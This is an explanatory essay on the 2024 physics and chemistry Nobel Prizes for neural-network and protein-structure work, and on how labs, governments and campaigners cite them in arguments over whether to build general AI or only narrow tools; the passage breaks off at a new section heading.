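# The 2024 Nobel Prizes for AI work as evidence in debates about general AI

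## What the two prizes were given for

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry to people who work on artificial intelligence. The physics prize, announced on 8 October, went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for research in the 1980s that laid much of the groundwork for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set from data rather than by a programmer. Half of the chemistry prize, announced the next day, went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other half went to David Baker, a biochemist, for designing proteins that do not occur in nature.

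| Prize | Laureates and employers | Share | Citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | John Hopfield (Princeton University), Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto) | one half each | "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" |
| Chemistry | David Baker (University of Washington and Howard Hughes Medical Institute) | one half | "for computational protein design" |
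| Chemistry | Demis Hassabis, John Jumper (both Google DeepMind) | one quarter each | "for protein structure prediction" |

The wording comes from the Academy's press releases *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) and *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). Each prize was worth 11 million Swedish kronor, or roughly $1 million according to *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel* (Science News, 2024).

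### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

Hopfield came to neural networks from the physics of magnets, where many atoms acting together produce effects that no single atom shows. He wondered whether a large collection of simple neurons might compute something in the same way. The network he published in 1982 is a kind of memory. Each node holds a 0 or a 1, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture, and every pair of nodes is joined by a connection with its own strength, or weight. To store a picture, the user sets the weights by a rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the connections between nodes that are on together. To recall the picture, the user feeds in a damaged copy and lets the nodes update one at a time. Node i adds up the weighted signals from all the others, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ, then switches to 1 if the sum is above zero and to 0 otherwise.

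It isn't obvious that this should end anywhere useful. The reason it does is a quantity that Hopfield took over from magnetism. He gave every state of the network an energy,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum counts each pair of nodes once. The terms that involve node i come to −sᵢhᵢ, so switching that node on changes the energy by −hᵢ. But the node switches on only when hᵢ is positive, and off only when it isn't. So no update can ever raise the energy, and the network must eventually settle. (This relies on the weights being symmetric, the same from i to j as from j to i.) Storing a pattern amounts to digging a valley in an energy landscape, and Hopfield compared recall to a ball that rolls downhill and stops in the nearest valley. A misspelled word, to take an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), slides towards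 the correct spelling. One network can hold several patterns at once, though the early version could not hold many.

A Hopfield network is meant to give back what someone has put into it. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Terrence Sejnowski and other colleagues between 1983 and 1985, does something more ambitious with nearly the same parts: it learns the statistics of a whole set of examples. Its nodes switch at random, with odds that depend on the energy, so that in the long run each state s turns up with probability

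P(s) ∝ e^(−E/T).

The Boltzmann machine uses the nineteenth-century formula that Ludwig Boltzmann applied to gases, with an artificial temperature, T. Under this formula, states with lower energy are more likely. The machine's visible nodes carry the data, and its hidden nodes let it represent patterns that pairs of visible nodes cannot express by themselves.

Training adjusts the weights until the patterns the machine produces when it runs freely have the same statistics as the examples. For each pair of nodes, the procedure compares how often both are on when the visible nodes hold real data with how often both are on when the machine runs freely. The weight between them goes up if the first figure is higher and down if it is lower. After training, the machine can generate new patterns of the same type as the examples, so the Academy called it an early generative model in its lay account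 of the prize, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024).

The original Boltzmann machine was very slow to train, since every adjustment needed two long simulations, and it found little practical use. The committee linked it to present-day AI through Hinton's later work. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a method of passing errors backwards through a network to correct its weights, could train networks with hidden layers to do things that networks without them could not. The Academy acknowledged that others had found the method earlier. Most people who tried to train networks with many densely connected layers still failed. In the 2000s Hinton turned to a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has no connections between nodes of the same type and trains much faster. In 2006 he and his colleagues used a stack of these to give a deep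 network good starting weights, one layer at a time, so that backpropagation could then finish training it.

Researchers later found other ways to get the same performance and no longer needed the Boltzmann step. The committee's claim is therefore historical, that these machines helped to start deep learning and so contributed even to modern systems that don't use them. The Academy also noted that Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 nodes and 435 connections, whereas a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, trained on vast amounts of text, can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. It attributed the rapid growth of machine learning from around 2010 to huge amounts of data and computing power. Some physicists immediately objected that none of this work was physics.

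### Predicting proteins and designing them

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. Each is a string of amino acids, of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape determines what the protein can do. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen concluded that the sequence alone determines the shape, so a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. But even a string of 100 amino acids could in theory take some 10⁴⁷ shapes, far too many to try. Laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography often took years to find the structure of a single protein. By 2024 the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, had about 200,000 entries, while more than 200 million protein sequences were known. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on that archive. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of prediction methods held every two years since 1994, AlphaFold2's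 predictions for most proteins were about as accurate as an experiment. Hassabis, Jumper and their team then predicted structures for nearly all the 200 million. By October 2024 more than two million people in 190 countries had used the system, according to the Academy's lay account, *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024).

Baker also started with predicting protein structures, and his program Rosetta did well when it made its debut at CASP in 1998. His group then saw that they could run it in reverse, by drawing a shape and having the program search for a sequence that would fold into it. In 2003 they published the result, Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had found in nature.

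The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) describes how Rosetta assembled short fragments of known structures from the Protein Data Bank, then made random changes and scored the results with an energy function. This function consisted of formulas for how atoms attract and repel each other, for hydrogen bonds, and for the effect of the surrounding water. Rosetta ranked many candidates by energy. Baker's group put the gene for the chosen sequence into bacteria, which made the protein, and X-ray crystallography showed that the protein matched the design down to the positions of the side chains.

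That procedure uses no neural network. *AI Comes to the Nobels* (2024), a *Nature* report republished in *Scientific American*, described Baker's half of the chemistry prize as going to design work "that did not employ machine learning". That is right for Top7 and the designs of the following years, but needs a small qualification for the recent ones. After CASP 2020, Baker added a transformer, the type of neural network that AlphaFold2 uses, to Rosetta, and the Academy noted that this had helped his design work too. Still, about a quarter of the money across the two prizes went to a line of research that began without machine learning and did well without it for more than fifteen years, so only half of the chemistry prize should be counted as a prize for AI.

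### Narrow AI, AGI and tool AI

Narrow AI is AI built and trained for one kind of task. AlphaFold2 is a very clear example, and both sides of the later argument agree on this. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, graded AI systems separately on performance and range of tasks. They put AlphaFold in the narrow column at the top performance grade, "Superhuman", because it does a single task better than the world's best scientists. They put ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, in the general column at the lowest grade of AI. On the other side, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also listed AlphaFold as narrow AI in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI.

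Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Beyond this common core, definitions vary considerably. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine of them, including the one in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Their own level of "Competent AGI" requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of that standard. For Aguirre, full AGI must match top human experts at essentially everything, which no individual human can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe a system with all the cognitive capabilities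 of humans, but concede that there is still no clear framework for measuring how close anyone is to building one.

The differences between these definitions matter a lot for judging whether AGI is near or already here, but AlphaFold2 meets none of them.

Tool AI is a campaigners' term that is easy to confuse with narrow AI. Aguirre uses it for AI that stays under human control because it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, though it may have one or two of them. AlphaFold2 qualifies easily because a user submits a sequence and gets a structure back. A fairly general assistant under firm human control would also qualify, so "we only need tool AI" is a weaker claim than "we only need narrow AI". Morris and colleagues at DeepMind use the word "tool" differently. In their scale of autonomy, they reserve "AI as a Tool" for automating mundane sub-tasks and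 put scientific discovery, with protein folding as the example, three levels higher.

### General methods and general systems

A lot of confusion about the prizes comes from mistaking a general method for a general system. A general method is a learning technique that people can use on many problems. Examples are neural network training and the transformer, which underlies both AlphaFold2 and large language models. But a system built with a general method can still be narrow. AlphaFold2 can't summarise a contract, though a transformer with different training could.

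*Discoveries behind AI* (2024), a set of slides for schools from Nobel Prize Outreach, says the physics prize recognises "methods that lay the foundation for the development of artificial intelligence". DeepMind's half of the chemistry prize was for AlphaFold2, a narrow system that such methods made possible. *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (Physics Today, 2024) notes that Hassabis and Jumper used the method whose developers won the physics prize. This is true of neural networks in general, but AlphaFold2 contains neither a Hopfield network nor a Boltzmann machine. The physics committee also made this connection, naming AlphaFold as the "most spectacular" scientific breakthrough so far from deep learning.

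No part of either prize was for a general system. The Academy published a press release, a lay account and a longer scientific background for each prize, and none of the six documents mentions AGI or any aim of building it. The lay account for chemistry describes how DeepMind moved from the board game Go to proteins, and presents Go as a means to better AI models. The committees came closest to the later arguments about general AI in the physics documents. The lay account says that "computers cannot think" and notes a wide-ranging discussion of the technology's ethics, and the scientific background ends by saying that the technology's future use depends on what humans choose to do with it.

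Both prize announcements mentioned benefit. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, said in the Academy's press release that the laureates' work "has already been of the greatest benefit", and gave the design of new materials as an example. The chemistry release ends with the statement that predicting and designing proteins "confers the greatest benefit to humankind". These phrases have little significance, because Alfred Nobel's will set that standard for all the prizes, and Nobel Prize Outreach uses the same formula for every one of them on its page *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*. The phrases also refer to the benefits of neural networks and protein science, without comparing them to what other kinds of AI might bring.

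People have since used the prizes publicly in three ways. Defenders of general-AI labs, companies whose stated aim is to build AGI, treat the chemistry prize as vindication because such a lab produced the winning work. Campaigners against AGI reply that the winning work was a narrow tool and that society can have such benefits without anything more general. Some cite the prize itself in making this argument, while others cite only AlphaFold. Hinton has used his standing as a laureate to warn of catastrophe from AI, including in his speech at the Nobel banquet.

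## The case that the chemistry prize vindicates general-AI labs

Demis Hassabis has made this case more fully than anyone else, in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024). Its 27 slides run from the founding of DeepMind to the prospect of AGI. Most are about proteins and other science, but he uses the ones at the beginning and end to make an argument about which kind of laboratory makes such discoveries and what it should build next.

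### The lecture of 8 December 2024

Hassabis began by saying that he and his co-founders set up DeepMind in 2010 "as a research lab to build AGI". They started with games because games were a good place to test learning systems. In 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and Hassabis stressed that it came up with new strategies as well as winning.

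He then went through the protein problem and AlphaFold2's results, and after that he asked what his systems had in common. His answer was that Go and protein folding both involve far too many possibilities to try one by one. So the system learns a model of the possibilities, from data or from simulation, and uses the model to guide a search towards whatever scores best on some objective. In Go, the network learns which moves are plausible, and the program looks ahead only along those. In drug discovery the same recipe would search among molecules. (The description fits AlphaGo better than AlphaFold2, which refines one prediction over several passes and does not search among rivals.)

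Hassabis called the recipe "a very general solution" that fits many problems. He listed six more examples from DeepMind's work, including finding eye disease in retinal scans, controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor and forecasting the weather. He also conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary, non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, protein folding is one of a great many natural patterns that such algorithms can model.

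The final step takes up a single slide, which describes AGI as "the ultimate general-purpose tool to help us understand the universe". Only a page on building AI responsibly separates it from the list of applications. In the lecture, Hassabis called AlphaFold a "proof point" and said it could usher in a new era of "digital biology", but he did not call it a proof point for AGI.

He came closer to filling that gap three months later, in a similar talk at Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he recalled that DeepMind's original plan had two steps: solve artificial intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He said the next advance would be to add AlphaGo-style planning to models that have some understanding of how the world works, such as Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. On his account, the connection between AlphaGo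 and AGI is partly technical, because the search method would carry over and a broad model of the world would replace the model of a board game. That is a real research proposal, although AlphaFold plays little part in it.

### The argument in print

About three weeks before the Nobel lecture, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for research, technology and society, set out the argument for a business readership in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (2024). They began with DeepMind's mission to build AGI, which they defined as a system able to perform almost any cognitive task at a human level. After AlphaGo, they wrote, the methods seemed ready for open problems in science, and protein folding was at the top of the list. AlphaFold solved it, and the Nobel committee recognised the solution. Hassabis and Manyika ended with the hope of "a new golden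 age of discovery" in which each advance speeds up the next.

Their most striking claim was that finding AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures by experiment would have taken about a billion years of PhD time. The estimate is based on the rule of thumb that one structure takes one student a whole doctorate, and it counts every prediction as worth as much as a structure measured in a laboratory.

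By February 2026 the argument no longer relied on the prize. In *AI is transforming science*, Manyika and Hassabis (2026) called AlphaFold "our first major proof point of AI's power to advance science" but did not mention AGI or the prize, which appears only in a biographical note under the article, with the wrong year. They instead cited the more than three million researchers who had used AlphaFold's database, over a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. They also cited newer systems, including AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of mutations. Their immediate purpose was to argue for wider access to such tools before an AI summit in India.

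AGI came up again in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In his introduction, Manyika called AlphaFold the first proof point for Hassabis's vision of solving scientific problems with AI. Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He proposed a severe test for it, which is to train a system on what people knew up to 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

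### Three claims in one

These texts run together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. The aim of building AGI led to AlphaFold.
2. AlphaFold's success makes further successes for AI in science likely.
3. A general system would do for science as a whole what AlphaFold did for protein structure.

Hassabis mostly supports the claim that the AGI aim mattered by giving the order of events, in which the mission came first, then the games, then the proteins. He gave a somewhat different explanation on the day of the award, in the telephone interview on the Nobel Prize's page *Demis Hassabis* (2024). He credited an environment modelled on Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, at its height, with experts from many fields under one roof and plenty of computing power. When the interviewer asked whether private ownership mattered, he said that good science could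 happen anywhere, and that expensive research might as well draw on private money. This is a good defence of well-funded industrial laboratories, but it doesn't show that the AGI aim mattered, because Bell Labs did very well without one. Whether the aim mattered depends on how DeepMind built AlphaFold.

The prediction of further successes has the most evidence behind it. By the time of the lecture, DeepMind had applied learning systems to many scientific problems, and Hassabis listed six of these systems. These examples show only that a general method is useful, because each system did its own narrow job.

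The argument that the prize vindicates a laboratory for pursuing AGI depends mostly on the remaining claim, the one about general systems. Under the *Daedalus* definition, that claim is almost automatically true, because a machine that could have found general relativity would obviously be useful to physicists. The open questions are whether anyone can build such a machine and whether AlphaFold is any evidence on that.

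### Amodei's laureate

The most detailed picture of what a general system might do for science comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the benefits he expected from "powerful AI", a term he uses because he dislikes "AGI". Such a system would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", would work on its own for days or weeks at a time, and could direct experiments through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

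The laureate in this definition is only a measure of ability, so the definition does not depend on who won the 2024 prizes. Amodei mentions the chemistry prize once, in parentheses, when he says that AlphaFold has reduced biologists' scepticism about AI. He thinks many biologists still see AI as a tool for analysing data that other people produce, and so expect bad data to give bad results. He argues that this view is wrong because powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new methods of measurement.

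Amodei estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of money or time. He argues that a small number of people make them, often repeatedly, and that many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. The successful projects were also often small ones that few people believed in. If talent is the main limit, a very large supply of capable researchers might raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, and biology would get through 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He does not expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others.

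Amodei cites AlphaFold, together with AlphaProteo, DeepMind's system for designing proteins, as a "proof of principle (albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain)". The qualification is a large concession. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that powerful AI will arrive fairly soon, and asks what would happen next. He presents the tenfold figure as a guess. He makes the benefits of a general system much more concrete than Hassabis does, but he doesn't argue that AlphaFold brings such a system closer.

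In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei took the definition he had used when discussing AI's benefits and applied it to the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him.

### Companies and governments

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited the prize to investors within weeks. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2024, he congratulated Hassabis and Jumper, said the award underscored "how critical our world-leading research is to the modern AI revolution", and went straight on to Gemini's abilities (Pichai, 2024). The prize is decent evidence that Google employs excellent scientists, but it is weak evidence about Gemini's abilities, because Gemini is a different kind of system.

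Google and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce have also cited the prize in lobbying, in footnotes. In February 2025 the US government asked for advice on its plan for AI. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, opens with the claim that AI has near-unlimited potential, including the power to speed up scientific discovery. The supporting footnote cites a news report of the chemistry prize, alongside a Google blog post and a McKinsey report. Google then asked for federal legislation to override state laws on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general ones, and for copyright rules that let companies train on publicly available material. It gave separate reasons for each request, so the prize serves only as background. Still, a state law on frontier models would probably not cover AlphaFold2. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce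 (2025), a business lobby, cited the Academy's press release in a footnote to its comments to the National Institutes of Health that July.

Kohli and Lue used the prize more directly in *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis*, when the department announced agreements with 24 organisations for its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. They offered the department's 17 national laboratories early access to AI co-scientist and later to AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, both of which run on Gemini. They cited AlphaFold and its Nobel Prize as evidence of what such partnerships can do, and credited Brookhaven National Laboratory's early work on the Protein Data Bank. They were using a prize for a narrow system to help recommend general ones, though the offer also included narrow systems for genetics and weather, which resemble AlphaFold much more closely.

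British politicians have mostly relied on the laureate's prestige. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) announced that "Nobel Prize-winner, Sir Demis Hassabis" was advising the government. He also told frontier AI companies that he wanted Britain to be the best state partner anywhere, and promised to test and understand AI before regulating it. In 2026 the government's venture fund, Sovereign AI (2026), invested in Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold. The fund introduced him as a Nobel laureate and "one of the defining figures in modern AI". The UK government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* also mentions the prize when it introduces the firm. It is reasonable to consider a prize for past work when backing the winner's next company, and Isomorphic at least works on a closely related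 problem.

Two European bodies have cited the same prize without using it to argue for AGI. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* cites AlphaFold's Nobel Prize in its opening paragraph, attributes the achievement to collaboration, and argues for a shared European resource for AI in science. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a public research organisation whose bioinformatics institute hosts AlphaFold's predictions, had already made its own case to the Commission in a submission that referred to the "Nobel prize-winning AlphaFold Protein Structure Database" (EMBL, 2025). That description is not quite accurate, since the Academy gave the prize for predicting structures and not for the database.

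Other official and semi-official arguments cite AlphaFold but not the prize, so they don't depend on who won it. In *A New National Purpose*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Boakye, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argued from AlphaFold's success to the promise of ever more powerful AI systems, much as Hassabis does. When the UK government announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, it cited AlphaFold's uses in research on crops and antimicrobial resistance.

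### The limits Hassabis set himself

Hassabis was more careful on the day of the award than many of the people who have since cited it. Adrian Smith, president of the Royal Society, welcomed the prize in the society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) as "a clear recognition of AI's transformative role in science". At a press conference that day, reported in Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment*, Hassabis said it was far too early to talk of AI being involved in every prize. He said that people ask the question and develop the hypothesis, and that AI systems could do neither: "It just sort of analyses data right now". This is almost exactly the picture of AI that Amodei was telling biologists to give up. Hassabis was describing the systems of 2024 and Amodei a future one, so they don't contradict each other, but Hassabis's description does show how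 far AlphaFold was from a virtual biologist.

Some coverage missed the distinction. Hassabis said that AI could not form hypotheses, but an article published the next day, *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress* (Lazzaro, 2024), presented the prize as progress towards his 2014 dream of "AI scientists" able to generate and test hypotheses about disease.

Later that month Hassabis told Axios (2024) that the prizes were perhaps "a watershed moment for AI", because the technology was now mature enough to help with discovery. He added that "we don't have to wait" for AGI, since AI could already revolutionise drug discovery, a point his critics could also use. In *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, a January 2025 interview with Albergotti (2025) for the news site Semafor, he said that AlphaFold had needed its own architecture, and that many deep scientific problems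 would continue to need specialised systems until general models became "truly, fully general". He also said that there aren't many problems like protein folding.

In *Daedalus* he listed how the systems of the time fell short of AGI. They lacked true creativity, by which he meant the ability to pose a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, rather than solve a problem posed by someone else. They were inconsistent, and could solve olympiad problems but make mistakes in elementary mathematics when a question changed slightly. They also did not keep learning after training. He expected general-purpose models to form the backbone of any AGI, but thought a few more breakthroughs might be necessary.

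He also said that scientists should think of AI as a tool for the next decade or so, with hypotheses still coming from human experts, and that it might later become more like a collaborator. That is hard to reconcile with the *Fortune* article of February 2026, where he and Manyika reported that AI co-scientist had independently proposed hypotheses that researchers had spent years developing. Perhaps he would distinguish these useful ideas within an existing line of research from a new theory like Einstein's. If so, his October 2024 claim that AI can't form hypotheses has become the much narrower claim that it can't yet form great ones.

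He applies the word "tool" to AGI itself, because of what people would use it for. A system with every human cognitive ability could easily fail the campaigners' test for tool AI and still be a tool in his sense.

Hassabis believes in the goal of general AI, but he does not think the present race between labs is a safe way to reach it. At Stanford in 2026 he still spoke of building "the ultimate tool for science", but the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and called for smart regulation.

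### From a narrow success to a general system

The main objection to this case is that its defenders assert the link between AlphaFold and AGI without demonstrating it. Every application on Hassabis's list was a narrow system. A run of narrow successes is a reason to expect more of them, and would support building specialised systems one field at a time at least as well as it would support building AGI. Hassabis's two-step plan weakens the case further, because DeepMind was supposed to solve intelligence first and then everything else, but it solved protein structure prediction before finishing the first step. Amodei explains what a general system would do but assumes its existence.

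The best reply starts from Hassabis's remark that few problems resemble protein folding. Protein folding had a clear question, some 170,000 known structures to learn from, and a regular blind contest to check the answers. Much of science lacks these advantages. Somebody has to find the right question, design the experiment and collect the data, and AlphaFold can do none of this. On this view, narrow systems will run short of suitable problems, and only something more general can take on the rest. A general system needn't replace the narrow ones, because it could use AlphaFold as a tool. Hassabis told Albergotti that developers of general models have to decide when a model should call on a separate tool and when to build the ability into the model itself. He cites the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and it is better evidence of that than any protein predictor.

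There is now also some direct evidence for the claim about general systems. AI co-scientist runs on a general model, and Kohli and Lue report that laboratory experiments validated its suggestions of existing drugs to try against liver fibrosis. It also predicted a mechanism of antimicrobial resistance that matched experimental results not yet published. The UK government's *AI Adoption Plan* for the life sciences attributes productivity gains to large language models such as Claude and Gemini as well as to Nobel-winning work on protein structure. This evidence supports the claim much better than AlphaFold does, but it is independent of the Nobel Prize, and the case relies less on the prize as the evidence gets stronger.

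A critic can accept all of this and still answer that human scientists can choose the questions, as they did for AlphaFold. To rebut this, a defender of general-AI labs needs something like Amodei's premise that science's greatest shortage is of capable researchers. The history of CRISPR gives that premise some support, but the obstacles Amodei himself lists, such as slow experiments, poor data and clinical trials, count against it. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to his essay, calls his vision inspiring but argues that achieving it first requires hard thinking about biology's existing bottlenecks. If those bottlenecks account for most of the delay, a virtual biologist would add less to what people can do with narrow tools than Amodei expects. AlphaFold can't settle this disagreement, because biologists had spent decades on the slow experimental work before DeepMind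 began.

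## The case that it shows narrow tools are enough

Opponents of AGI start from the fact that AlphaFold2 is a narrow system, which Google DeepMind's own researchers accept. John Jumper told the radio programme Science Friday that it was "specially trained just for this task" and not exactly like a chatbot. In his Nobel Prize interview on the day of the award, Hassabis spoke of what the best scientists could do when "paired with these kinds of tools". Opponents argue that if a program like that can win its makers a prize for the greatest benefit to humankind, society can have the benefits of AI without building machines that could replace people.

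Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AlphaFold2 is a narrow system under human control.
2. It has brought great benefits.
3. The other important problems that people hope AI will solve resemble protein structure closely enough for human scientists with narrow tools to solve them.
4. AGI carries a serious risk of disaster, and that risk outweighs any benefits that would come later, or never, without it.
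5. So people should build narrow tools and not AGI.

The chemistry prize supports the claims about AlphaFold2 itself, but it isn't evidence about the dangers of AGI. The case for narrow tools depends mostly on the claim that other problems resemble protein structure. Without that claim, AlphaFold shows only that some great benefits don't need AGI. This is enough to refute the view that giving up AGI means giving up all the benefits of AI. But one example can't show that society would lose very little, which is what campaigners usually want to say.

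### Who cites the prize

The best-known people who make this case hardly use the chemistry prize. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, spoke against AGI in Lisbon five weeks after the announcement. Nextgov's report of the talk, *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, mentions neither the prize nor AlphaFold. A year later he used AlphaFold as an example, again without the prize, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an AI-written summary from the conference's organisers. The Nobel Prize that Aguirre mentions in *Keep the Future Human* is Hinton's, which he uses to add authority to Hinton's warnings. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites protein folding but not the prize. He made his argument before the prizes were announced, in the Foresight Institute's podcast episode *The Case for Narrow AI* (July 2024).

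Less prominent writers do cite the prize, for various purposes. A guest editorial, The Dominion Post's *AI a powerful tool to benefit mankind*, contrasted the two prizes. Hinton had warned that machines might someday get smarter than people; it answered "Perhaps", then turned to the chemistry prize as an example of AI helping people now. The editorial gives a reason to feel better about AI in general but doesn't argue against building AGI. An article in Scientific American called AlphaFold "a tool par excellence" and compared it to the blue light-emitting diodes that won the 2014 physics prize. The article also noted that AlphaFold2 struggles with loops, a kind of structure that matters in drug design.

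Two other pieces cite the prize to dispute the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. *Superintelligence won't cure cancer*, a newsletter essay, points out that the Protein Data Bank dates from 1971 and that the CASP contests began long before DeepMind existed, and calls the AI "the last layer". Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* mentions the Nobel and says that AlphaFold worked so well because it solved "one of biology's most tractable problems". Both are good arguments against expecting a superintelligence to repeat AlphaFold's success everywhere, but they apply equally to narrow tools.

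### Where Tegmark and Aguirre draw the line

In his 2024 talk, Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Many people in the audience raised their hands when he asked who wanted AI that would help cure diseases, but he saw none when he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it. The show of hands proves little, because general-AI labs promise the cures and say they will avoid the replacement. His better argument was a comparison with biotechnology. Nobody would believe that society must leave all biotechnology unregulated, including human cloning, in order to have vaccines, since companies make safe medicines under legal safety standards. Tegmark thinks the claim that useful AI tools depend on unregulated AGI is just as false. The Future of Life Institute later posted the talk as *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (2024).

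In 2025 Tegmark proposed counting an AI system as a controllable tool if it has only one or two of three properties: domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold has great intelligence in one domain. A self-driving car also has autonomy, but it can only drive. A system with all three properties could replace people altogether. Aguirre's definition of tool AI uses the same three properties.

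Yampolskiy explains why a narrow system should be easier to control. Someone who builds a program to book flights can list the ways it might go wrong, such as a departure date after the arrival date, and test for each. Nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that developers should pick a problem, with protein folding as "a great example", and train an advanced model to do only that job. A person would then use the model to cure diseases. He had earlier argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people get a second chance after someone hacks an account, but would not get one after a failure of general AI.

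Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could ever control. Tegmark would lift a ban once scientists had shown that superintelligence was safe and the public had accepted it. Aguirre also does not rule out more powerful systems later.

Aguirre permits much more than Yampolskiy in the meantime. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of his essay on what to build instead, he allows general systems at human level, "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and combinations of AI components that people can monitor. He also describes a hybrid that would use half its computing budget for general training and half for one specialism, making it superhuman in that specialism and near-human in general intelligence. He does not claim that every tool is harmless, and compares tool AI to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. AlphaFold is among the safest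 of the systems he would permit, so its record is little evidence of how useful or controllable the others would be.

### What waiting would cost

Aguirre argues that tool AI can give people "(almost) everything" they want from AI. In response to Amodei's picture of a data centre full of geniuses, he says that there are already millions of human scientists and that good tools would bring out their genius. He concedes that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and writes that "This is a real cost."

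He thinks waiting is worth it because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. If people wait and AGI turns out to be safe, they can still build it later and almost everyone will get the benefits. If they rush and it turns out to be unsafe, they may not get another chance. New treatments would also be of little use in a society that AI had thrown into war or collapse.

Many people fall outside "almost everyone". Transformer puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, or nearly 10 million a year. If AGI prevented all of them from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 10 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.125% chance of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average, so a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.125 percentage points. Including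 other diseases would make that threshold several times higher, while counting future generations would make it enormously lower.

Aguirre doesn't do this calculation, but it shows what his argument needs. People should accept the wait if they put the risk from AGI at several per cent and think a delay would remove a good part of it, but not if they think the risk is tiny or that the delay wouldn't make AGI any safer. Whether narrow tools are enough hardly affects this choice, because a person could believe that AGI would bring cures that nothing else could and still want to wait for them.

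Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. In a passage that Transformer quotes, she writes that she will "wait a little longer for a cure" if that lets society approach AI more carefully.

### Javorsky and the bottlenecks in cancer research

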